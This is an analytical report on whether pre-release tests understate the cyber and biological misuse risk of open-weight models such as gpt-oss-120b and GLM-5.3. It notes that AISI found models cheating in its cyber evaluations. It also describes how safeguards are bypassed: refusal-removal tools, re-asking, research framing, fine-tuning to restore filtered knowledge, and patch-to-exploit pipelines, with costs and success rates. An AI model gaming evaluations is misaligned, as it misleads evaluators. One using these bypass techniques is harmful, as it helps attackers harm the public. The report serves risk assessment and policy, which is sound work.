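Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, and the next OpenAI model that AISI reported on passed every one. If attackers get each level of capability a few months after closed developers do, the absolute risk from open-weight models will keep rising even if the lag never changes. The lag matters for marginal risk because closed models have working safeguards that open-weight ones lack. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread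 of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks did not work on Claude models with safeguards on.

### Scores without malicious fine-tuning

Neither institute reports fine-tuning these open-weight models to make them better at attacks. In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI says its results probably underestimate GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro slightly because it did no specific elicitation for them. Anthropic did alter GLM-5.3's weights, according to Kumari, but to weaken its refusals, not to teach it new skills.

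The scores are therefore a lower bound on what someone could do with the weights. Removing refusals would probably not raise them much, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, and AISI overcame DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. Any increase from a malicious fine-tuning test would have to come from training in cyber skills and from better scaffolding.

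Such training added almost nothing to gpt-oss-120b's performance, which suggests that a model's test score can be close to the most it can achieve. By contrast, GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, although Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that both use the same base model and that every gain came from later training. The company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone who judged the danger of GLM-5.2 by its test scores in June would have missed how much its base model could still learn. Few attackers could repeat Z.ai's training, so the comparison shows what is possible rather than what a typical attacker would achieve.

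Kimi K3 may also have had room to improve. The Decoder suggests that it did badly on exploits because Moonshot trained it largely on the output of Claude models, which block advanced requests about attacks. An American official has accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If The Decoder's explanation is correct, Kimi K3 has strong general skills but was trained on little material about attacks, so extra training might help it more than it helped gpt-oss-120b. Nobody has published a test of this.

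The limits on computing also lower the measured capability. The institutes stopped each run on The Last Ones after 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and AISI has found in other work that models show more capability when such limits are raised.

A model's score overstates what it could do against an unfamiliar target if the model remembers published code or gets the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. The ExploitBench results therefore probably understate how well the models could score on that test after further training, but overstate how well they would do with flaws nobody has written about.

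### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This is good evidence that capable models help defenders, but weak evidence that open weights do, because these defenders used a closed model under restricted access.

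Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is better evidence for open weights, because safeguards on closed models hindered the investigation. CBS News reported that these models included Claude Opus and Fable. A programme for trusted defenders could solve this problem for companies that have already joined. A company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply, but it can download an open-weight model immediately.

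Low prices also give attackers a strong reason to use open-weight models. In November 2026, the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the company's tasks on simulated corporate networks, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Vals' chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, said the low price gives defenders a strong reason to use open-weight models.

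AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers have models as good. But users are protected only once the developer has written a fix and they have installed it. With a four-month lag, defenders finish in time if the whole process takes three months, but users are exposed for two months if it takes six. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to make much difference.

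Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to examine security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Kumari, Anthropic achieved something similar for Chrome with a smaller version of GLM-5.3, which combined two known flaws in eight hours for $20.40 and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. These results explain why the NCSC now tells organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days.

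Defenders also have more checking to do, because they have to deal with every real flaw, while an attacker can stop after finding one useful one. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), one set of automated tests produced 759 crashes that might have indicated new flaws, but only nine turned out to be real when people examined them.

The benefit to defenders therefore depends mostly on how quickly they can act. A browser company that can update nearly all its users within a day gains a great deal from a model that finds flaws, but a hospital running old equipment that nobody can update gains very little. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them off the internet. If, as Sanabria observes, criminals still get in through flaws that have been public for years, many organisations are failing to install the fixes they already have, and a model that finds more flaws won't help them.

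## How much capability is added after release

Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests by giving the same base model further training. But Z.ai is a leading developer and was working on its own model, whereas a pre-release test has to estimate what outsiders will do with downloaded weights. For gpt-oss-120b, the clearest gains since release are in programming contests. Nobody appears to have published later results on the biology and cybersecurity tests that OpenAI used, so the evidence about dangerous skills is mostly indirect.

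### Repeated attempts and better scaffolding

Wallace and colleagues gained at most a few points when they spent more computation on each answer, whether they put many answers to a vote or had the model choose among possible next steps. (The model's puzzle scores already allowed 12 attempts at each challenge.)

Two months after the release, researchers at Nvidia got far better performance from the same weights in a different field. They gave an unaltered gpt-oss-120b the problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). The contest has six problems worth 100 points each, which the team split into 39 subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and an automatic grader scores each one.

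The model wrote up to 5,000 programs for each subtask. The team's software ran them on test inputs and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. The model then compared programs from different groups in pairs, and the software submitted programs from the groups that won most often. The table shows how the score depended on the number of programs and the selection method.

| Programs written per subtask | How the software chose what to submit | Score out of 600 |
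|---|---|---|
| 50 | grouping and comparison | 332 |
| 5,000 | at random | 300 |
| 5,000 | most common outputs | 314 |
| 5,000 | grouping and comparison | 447 |

The top score comes from a single run and is only about eight points above the gold medal threshold of 438, so luck may have contributed to the medal. The improvement over random choice is much too large to attribute to luck.

Writing 5,000 programs helped little without a good way to choose which ones to submit. If 1% of the programs for a problem are correct, 50 random submissions have a 39% chance of including a correct one. If better selection raises the share of correct programs among the submissions to 5%, the chance rises to 92%.

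The table also helps to explain OpenAI's result. On a hard problem, correct answers are rare and the most common answer may well be a shared mistake, so voting adds little, as it did in the olympiad. OpenAI was right about voting, but its finding doesn't extend to every use of repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues said they had not tried a method closely related to Nvidia's, in which a model judges many candidate answers.

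The run used about 14.6 billion tokens, half of them for the comparisons. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $7,300, less than 1% of the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's threat model.

Better software can also reduce the computation needed. Much the same Nvidia team built a newer system that uses the official scores from each round of ten submissions to improve the next (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). It writes at most 1,000 programs per problem, or 6,000 for the whole contest, compared with 195,000 in the earlier system. With this system, a smaller model that the team had trained for such contests scored 468. Because the models differ, it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the software.

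### From programming contests to attacks

Repeated attempts help in programming contests because a grader immediately shows whether a program works, and a wrong answer carries almost no penalty. Searching a private copy of a program for flaws also gives immediate feedback, with almost no penalty for failed attempts.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue for this reason in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that a model's cybersecurity skills are especially open to improvement by attackers. They tested an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% on average in a single attempt. With eight hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of under $36, the team raised that to above 81% without using outside data or a stronger model.

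The best method tested let the model revise its instructions after each failure, which worked better than simply trying again. Training the model on 33 of its own successful solutions also improved its results on new puzzles. Training for longer made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries.

This result doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's, because the puzzles were easy, the model was weaker than gpt-oss-120b, and the baseline was a single attempt, whereas OpenAI already allowed 12 attempts. Wei and colleagues also expect a small budget to achieve much less when the attacker can't reset the target, as on a live system that locks accounts after failed logins. In that case, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand and then gets one real attempt.

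The olympiad result is therefore a reason to expect gpt-oss-120b to do better at searching software for flaws than OpenAI's puzzle scores suggest. It is a much weaker reason to expect better performance in a live intrusion. It is hardly evidence for biology, where an experiment can take weeks rather than the seconds needed to check a program, and a novice can't run 5,000 versions to find the one that works.

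### Further training and newer teachers

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-120b more dangerous. Ficek and colleagues measured how much this kind of training adds compared with others. They first trained Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer open-weight model, generated 1.2 million examples from 22,000 contest problems. The team then applied reinforcement learning and finally added a system of repeated submissions. The scores are for the 2025 olympiad.

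| Stage | Score out of 600 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 130 | |
| After imitating the newer model's solutions | 280 | 150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 11 |
| With repeated submissions and feedback | 468 | 177 |

Reinforcement learning added the least. When the team applied it to the original model, without the worked examples, the score rose only from 130 to about 149. They suggest the gain was small partly because the model tries each problem 16 times, and if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reward. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that solves it 0.1% of the time has less than a 2% chance.

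Reinforcement learning works well for making a model reliable at something it already does occasionally, but poorly for teaching it a skill it almost never shows. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning improved gpt-oss-120b so little in cybersecurity, where the model failed on every simulated network when it had no hints. The small gain does not show that other kinds of training would also fail.

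OpenAI tried imitation, using successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. However, o3 itself scored only three points higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on the professional puzzles, so imitating its precursor probably couldn't have helped much. Nvidia trained Nemotron-3-Nano to imitate a model that was much further ahead, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55% on the olympiad with one attempt per problem, compared with 22% for the original Nano. Imitation closed about three quarters of that gap. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra started at 46%, and imitation closed about half of its gap, with fewer examples and less training.

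These fractions allow a rough estimate of how much gpt-oss-120b might gain from a newer teacher model, such as GLM-5.2. On the same measure, gpt-oss-120b scores 41% and GLM-5.2 scores 66%. If training gpt-oss-120b to imitate GLM-5.2 closed between half and three quarters of that gap, its score would rise by 13 to 19 points. OpenAI could not have used GLM-5.2 in a pre-release test, because it came out ten months after gpt-oss-120b.

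Open-weight models can also learn from closed models. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training open-weight models on a stronger model's harmless outputs narrowed the gap in harmful capability between them by about 40%.

An attacker would find Nvidia's approach hard to copy in full. It required thousands of problems with reliable automatic graders, which programming contests have produced for two decades. OpenAI had 264 puzzles for its cybersecurity training and nothing comparable for laboratory work. A group might do much better than OpenAI did if it first built a large private collection of realistic attack problems.

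### Restoring filtered knowledge

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model never learns it. If attackers can easily teach the model that material after release, a test that doesn't include this step will understate what they can do.

O'Brien and colleagues found that such filtering is harder to undo than other safeguards. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main collection. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by tuning the filtered models on biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this tuning as models whose defences were added after training. Tuning on unrelated text quickly undid some of those other defences but did not restore the filtered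 models' biology knowledge.

AISI, whose researchers took part in the work, cited the tenfold advantage in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But 10,000 steps of tuning cost little. In October 2026 a team that included AISI researchers estimated that one such run takes about ten processor-hours and costs $50. At that rate, ten times as much tuning as O'Brien's team tried would cost about $500. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable text to train on and knows how to fine-tune a model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reversing the filter would cost less than $100.

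Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, training protein language models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as other language models learn from text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins and left their performance on others almost unchanged. But in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, only the two largest models became clearly worse, and most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

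Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning made a medium-sized model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on viral ones.

Larger models are harder to restore. The model with 3 billion parameters was 20 times the size of the one with 150 million, and recovery cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much. If the steepest version of that trend held up to the size of gpt-oss-120b, recovery would cost a little under $20,000. That is a long extrapolation between very different kinds of model, but the result is far below the budget OpenAI assumed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and also found that filtering works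 better on larger models.

Other work on biological models also raises doubts about the durability of data filtering. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that excluded knowledge "can be rapidly recovered in some cases via fine-tuning". According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them if the missing data is public. Filtering is therefore more useful for data that is hard to obtain, such as a specialist's unpublished notes, than for the many protein sequences in public databases.

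Training a model on the material that was filtered out should only bring it to about the capability it would have had without the filter. The possible gain therefore depends on how much capability the filter removed. OpenAI did not measure this for the hazardous documents it removed from gpt-oss-120b's training text, although a developer is best placed to do so because it knows exactly what it filtered out.

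### Falling costs

A fine-tuning project that only a company can afford today may be affordable for a hobbyist in a few years. If a project costs $700,000 today and cheaper hardware lowers the cost by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same project will cost about $255,000 after three years. If better training methods also cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the cost will fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, to about $9,400 after three years.

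| Yearly improvement in methods | Combined with 1.4-fold cheaper hardware | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | $255,000 |
| 2-fold | 2.8 | $32,000 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | $9,400 |
| 4-fold | 5.6 | $4,000 |

The 4.2-fold rate is very uncertain. It assumes that methods for improving old weights advance as fast as methods for training new models, which nobody appears to have measured. Some advances, such as a better internal design, help only people who train a model from scratch. As the table shows, modest changes in the assumption change the result eightfold, from $32,000 to $4,000.

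Computation is only part of the cost. Specialists still have to collect and check the training data, and their time does not get cheaper as fast as computation does. AI agents could reduce the cost of this work too. GovAI identifies language models that help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models as a separate risk.

Falling prices matter most for expensive improvements, such as Nvidia's training on more than a million examples. Wei's team spent less than $36 and Maiwald's less than $80, so money was never much of an obstacle to using methods like theirs. An attacker who doesn't use these cheaper methods today probably lacks the skill, the data or the interest.

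### Replacement by newer models

Sceptics can reply that few people will improve old weights when they can download better ones. The contest scores support this argument. Ten months after gpt-oss-120b came out, GLM-5.2 scored 25 percentage points higher on the olympiad, with one attempt per problem. At that rate, someone who spent months adding ten points to the older model could have got the same gain by waiting about four months for a newer one.

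An attacker also doesn't necessarily need bigger hardware to benefit. After Nvidia's training, Nemotron-3-Nano beat gpt-oss-120b on all three programming tests that Ficek and colleagues used, even though it has only about a quarter as many parameters. Nemotron-3-Nano gained a great deal from training after release, but it was also a newer model to begin with.

This reply greatly weakens the claim that gpt-oss-120b will grow steadily more dangerous as people work on it. It does less to answer the broader worry about open-weight models, because much of what attackers learn on one model carries over to the next. Scaffolding and training data can be reused with other models. Nvidia's system of repeated submissions also worked on the larger Nemotron-3-Ultra, raising its score from 304 points to 502. An attacker who switches to a newer model can reuse such software, and that model's pre-release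 test may have missed the capability the software adds.

The argument that newer models will make older ones irrelevant also depends on developers continuing to publish better weights. If they stop at some level of capability, because of a law or because their own test results alarm them, the last models released before that point will remain the best that attackers can get. Attackers would then apply years of cheaper training and better scaffolding to those models. Old weights are therefore most likely to exceed the capability measured in their original tests if developers become more cautious about new releases. A developer publishing a model near a danger threshold can't assume that a stronger one will soon make it irrelevant.

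## Who alters released weights, and what they have done with them

OpenAI's test assumes a single attacker who knows how to retrain a model, has a seven-figure budget and wants to do harm. Few of the people known to alter released models fit that description. Most remove a model's refusals, which now takes little skill or money, and publish the result. Someone else who could not have altered the model may then misuse it.

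### Counting altered models

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had altered with one popular method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the developer of a program that automates the removal of refusals claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total. One person can download a model many times, so the number of users could be lower.

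Other counts vary widely because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 models without safeguards, but that count includes ordinary models that never had any, one of them with over 19 million downloads. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports more than 29,000 repositories (pages from which people download a model) in late September 2026, counting every one that advertises a model as uncensored or without safeguards.

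Many of those are copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 (28%) held an original altered model, and most of the rest held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. If the same proportion holds for the 29,000, about 8,000 of them are originals. These figures are rough because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the repositories and did not check its accuracy against human judgements.

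At least 1,055 accounts had published altered models. Most had published only one, but 22 accounts published 31% of the altered models that weren't compressed copies. A largely separate group makes the compressed copies, and three accounts made 52% of those. One of the three belongs to a student, and another takes requests from the public. A commercial chatbot service commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker of such models. Some of these people have political motives. The developer of the refusal-removing program told NPR, in a report that WXXI carried, that he objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable.

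His program reduced the work to a single command in late 2025. Over the next few months, according to 10a Labs, people published about 338 original altered models a month, up from 89. But the number of applications built on such models had begun to rise months earlier, when the models became easier to install. Use of altered models seems to depend more on how easy they are to install than on how many are available.

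Many of the altered models are also small. About 41% of the repositories hold models with three to eight billion parameters, which can run on a laptop but are usually much less capable than the far larger gpt-oss-120b. People alter larger models too. Transformer reported hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals by September 2025, and CBS News reports that altered versions of popular models now appear within three days of release.

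### Removing refusals and adding ability

Most known derivatives of released models appear to have lost only their refusals. Such a derivative has no more knowledge than the original, whereas evaluators also try to add new ability. WXXI cites research by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, which found that one method now accounts for more models on Hugging Face than all other ways of removing safeguards combined. That method suppresses refusals but adds no new knowledge or ability.

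Nobody appears to have counted the language models that people have trained for new dangerous abilities. 10a Labs found 178 malicious datasets and 547 models that people had made by merging others, sometimes to improve general skills such as reasoning. Lin and colleagues distinguish models trained on harmful material from models trained on data without refusals, but harmful material can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests without making it more skilled. One model trained on harmful material answered 93% of the harmful requests in their tests, but this does not show that its answers would work. Searches for words like "uncensored" would also miss METR's example of a biology start-up that publishes a model it has retrained for its own research.

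Removing refusals matters most for unskilled users, because they can neither retrain a model nor easily trick it. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse to help terrorists. CBS News reports that one small Llama model scored 97 as released and about 3 after somebody removed its refusals. An unskilled user can download the altered version for free. What they gain depends on the information already in the model, so the most relevant result in OpenAI's test is the one after anti-refusal training alone. That training produced most of the gain on the long-form threat questions.

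New abilities matter more for the worst case because they could take a model past a danger threshold it had not reached. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on open-weight safeguards, estimates in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that fine-tuning a model to remove safeguards or sharpen harmful skills would cost a few thousand dollars at most. That is plausible for removing refusals, but to add new skills an attacker would also need good training data, which even OpenAI's team had trouble finding.

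Altered models might also affect how many people attempt an attack. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told NPR that he worries less about the information models provide than about models cheerfully encouraging violent plans, especially when the user has no other social contact. Guerra at RAND raised the same possibility, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Documented misuse

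The evidence of harm is strongest for images. Altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This doesn't require a laboratory's budget, and because making the image is already a crime, the harm requires no further step. In biology and cybersecurity, an attacker still has to turn the model's output into a working attack.

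Criminals also use altered language models, though most of the evidence is about what they offer one another. Lin and colleagues found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, mainly for sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots that others sell. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including nine dedicated malware generators.

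According to 10a Labs, the makers of the hacking and malware tools took an existing altered model and added instructions, software tools and a user interface, without training it further. Two tools that 10a Labs describes in detail had 201 and 25 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they don't seem to have been very popular. An application on GitHub may have no users, and none of these counts includes victims.

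The evidence about extremists is thinner. WXXI reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. If the claim is true, the model supplied information, but there is no report of an attempt to use it. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Casper also mentions an attack in India in which people consulted AI models about making toxic substances such as ricin, but does not specify whether the models were open.

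The most detailed account of a terrorist group using AI is Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which concerns "major frontier systems", probably the large companies' closed models. In it, a researcher describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said the group had used AI since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, plan tactics, learn from failed attacks and improve its security. The researcher also says the Houthis in Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming assistant, to write guidance software for a rocket. Interviews can't show how much of this the groups would have managed without AI, but they suggest it gave practical help with real violence.

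This partly contradicts Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, which summarises an article from May 2026. That article found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operations, and called many of the feared threats hypothetical. It also argued that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. An altered model that runs free on a laptop now meets most of those conditions, though perhaps not reliability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits the Boko Haram interviews well.

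The Boko Haram and Houthi cases support the sceptics on marginal risk, since the groups apparently got help without altering any weights. Refusals are often easy to get around. An earlier Tech Against Terrorism test of 27 models found that presenting the same technical request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. Some questions useful to armed groups also look harmless, such as how to jump a trench on a motorcycle.

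But closed-model developers can improve their safeguards and ban users, who may then turn to open-weight models. In the same test, two altered open models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. An open-weight release makes more difference when closed developers are better at keeping attackers out.

### What the lack of a known disaster shows

Anthropic can look for customers who use Claude in an attack, but Moonshot cannot see what people do with Kimi K3 on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses as evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. Such analyses will tend to miss models that people run privately. Outsiders usually learn about private use only if somebody boasts about it, a forum leaks or the police seize a computer.

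A short list of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If 200 people misused an open-weight model and each had a 1% chance of coming to public attention, there would be about a 13% chance ($0.99^{200}$) that the public never heard of any of them. Data are poor even for common crimes. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as well documented, but say that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited.

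People would notice a mass-casualty attack, although they might not learn that a model had helped. In October 2026, 14 months after the release of gpt-oss-120b, Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there had been no major biological or chemical incidents so far. If open-weight models led to such attacks at an average rate of $r$ a year, independently of one another, and investigators discovered the model's role in a share $s$ of them, the chance of no known case in $t$ years would be

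$$e^{-rst}$$

The table applies this to the 14 months, with invented rates.

| Average number of attacks a year | Chance of no known case if investigators always discover the model's role | Chance if they discover it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 17% |
| 1 | 31% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 94% |
| 0.0033 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The lack of a known attack is therefore fairly strong evidence against the claim that open-weight models already cause several such attacks a year, but almost no evidence against a rate of one attack in ten years. The rate in the last row is roughly what the earlier estimate of 100,000 deaths a year implies, so someone who accepted that estimate would not have expected to see an attack yet.

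Fourteen months may also be too long a period, because open-weight models much stronger than gpt-oss-120b have been available for much less time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only in August 2026. According to Transformer, the *International AI Safety Report* has warned that future open-weight models are likely to help even moderately skilled people with cyber attacks or biological experiments. Attackers also need time to prepare, particularly in biology, so a year without reported incidents is much better evidence about 2024's models than about 2026's.

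### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Casper and three colleagues, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. A major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that current trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already.

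He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. An attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong. But if the attackers used a poorly protected closed model, his prediction would be correct and the attack would still be no evidence that releasing weights is dangerous. A cyber attack could also cause $1 billion in damage without injuring anyone, and would be a poor guide to the risk from biology.

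Casper also thinks an open-weight model might match the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, so people can check this forecast much sooner. It is about capability, and a model could reach that level without anyone using it in a major attack.

An attack that clearly involved an open-weight model would not by itself show that the developer's test had failed. Investigators would have to find out which version the attackers used and whether anyone had trained it for new abilities. They could then compare it with the version the evaluators tested. If the attackers had only removed the refusals and the model did no more than the evaluators had measured, the test would have been right about capability, and the mistake would have been in judging how much harm that capability could cause.

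## What evidence would settle the question

Evaluators can check whether a pre-release test measured capability correctly, without waiting for an attack, by testing the same weights again a year or two later and comparing the scores. Checking whether people inferred too much harm from the scores is harder, because it requires trials with volunteers and good records of misuse. The table lists five kinds of evidence and the results that would support each side.

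| Evidence | Supports "the test overstates" | Supports "the test understates" |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests, repeated on the best derivatives after 6, 12 and 24 months | No derivative matches the developer's fine-tuned version | A derivative clearly beats that version |
| Scores at several levels of fine-tuning effort, with a forecast made before release | Later derivatives fall short of the forecast | Later derivatives exceed the forecast |
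| Randomised trials of a fine-tuned open-weight model, a safeguarded closed model and the internet alone | People with the open-weight model do no better than the others | They do much better than both other groups |
| Incident reports that name the model and its contribution | Attackers got little useful help | An altered model supplied abilities that evaluators had missed |
| Danger thresholds published before testing | Models above the threshold give volunteers little help in trials | Models below the threshold give them a lot |

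### Testing the same weights again

For gpt-oss-120b, the six-month retest was due in February 2026 and the twelve-month retest in August. Nobody appears to have published either. OpenAI is best placed to run one, because several of the tests are its own and because a fair comparison should include the maliciously fine-tuned weights, which Wallace and colleagues did not release.

Evaluators would need to test the strongest derivatives of gpt-oss-120b they can find, since an unskilled attacker could download those. They would also need to fine-tune the original weights again, with current methods and the same seven-figure budget, to see what a skilled attacker could now achieve. Without this second test, low scores for the derivatives might only mean that people lost interest in the model when better ones came out. Running the original weights with newer scaffolding and no further training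 would show how much of any gain came from the scaffolding.

The old and new scores also have to be comparable. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI uses GPT-4o to grade the answers, and a different grader might score the same answers differently. Retesters should score the 2025 versions again alongside the new ones. They should also ignore small differences, because OpenAI evaluates models on 52 TroubleshootingBench questions and two more correct answers raise the score by almost four points.

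Public test questions can overstate progress, since people may have trained later derivatives on them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models roughly four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Familiarity with the public questions is one possible reason. TroubleshootingBench should be less prone to this problem because its protocols are unpublished.

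Some of the necessary software already exists. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks on safeguards, ways of measuring the results and defences in one open-source package. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* measures a model's dangerous capabilities before and after removing its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference between the two measurements grew with model size. Such tools make it easier to repeat tests on many models, but they concentrate on safeguards, so evaluators would have to add the training in dangerous skills themselves. Casper and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on the choice of attack and training settings, so two teams could get different results from the same weights.

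If a serious new attempt after two years failed to raise gpt-oss-120b's score, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had not underestimated the model's capability. It would be weaker evidence about other models, which may have more left to gain. Evaluators also can't test derivatives that their makers keep private.

### Scores at each level of effort

Evaluators can't tell from a single final score whether the model was still improving when they stopped. In an invented example, two models both score 28% after $1 million of fine-tuning.

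| Spent on fine-tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 22% | 22% |
| $100,000 | 25% | 27% |
| $1 million | 28% | 28% |
| $10 million (forecast) | 31% | 28.2% |

Model A gains three percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Model B's gain shrinks to a fifth of the previous one with each tenfold increase, so it will never get much above 28%. If the cost of fine-tuning fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, the uncertain rate used in the section on capability added after release, $1 million would buy as much fine-tuning two years after release as $17.6 million did at release. The forecast would then be about 32% for Model A and still about 28% for Model B.

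If a developer published these forecasts before release, others could check the method as well as the model. If Model A's best derivative scored 32% two years later, evaluators would have some reason to trust similar forecasts and could allow a safety margin of about four points. A score of 40% would mean the forecast had missed something, perhaps better scaffolding, and the next model would need a larger margin.

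OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss-120b. It published a chart of a biology score rising during training, but the chart measures training in steps, which readers can't convert into money or working time. METR had also asked for plots showing how biology and cybersecurity scores rise when a model uses more computation to answer. According to METR, OpenAI provided them for one evaluation.

Wallace and colleagues come closest to making a forecast when they estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. This would be fairly easy to check, since the puzzles come from public competitions and anyone can run gpt-oss-120b. The method would have underestimated what repeated attempts can achieve if the model reached 75% after 50 attempts, and overestimated it if the model was still well below 75% after 367.

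Developers would need to measure effort in the same way before anyone could compare their curves. Casper and colleagues note that some researchers count tokens, while others count steps or computation. Money and skilled working time would be more useful, because they can be compared directly with the attacker's resources in a threat model. Each chart should also show the model's general ability, because Zloczower and colleagues found that harmful training can damage it.

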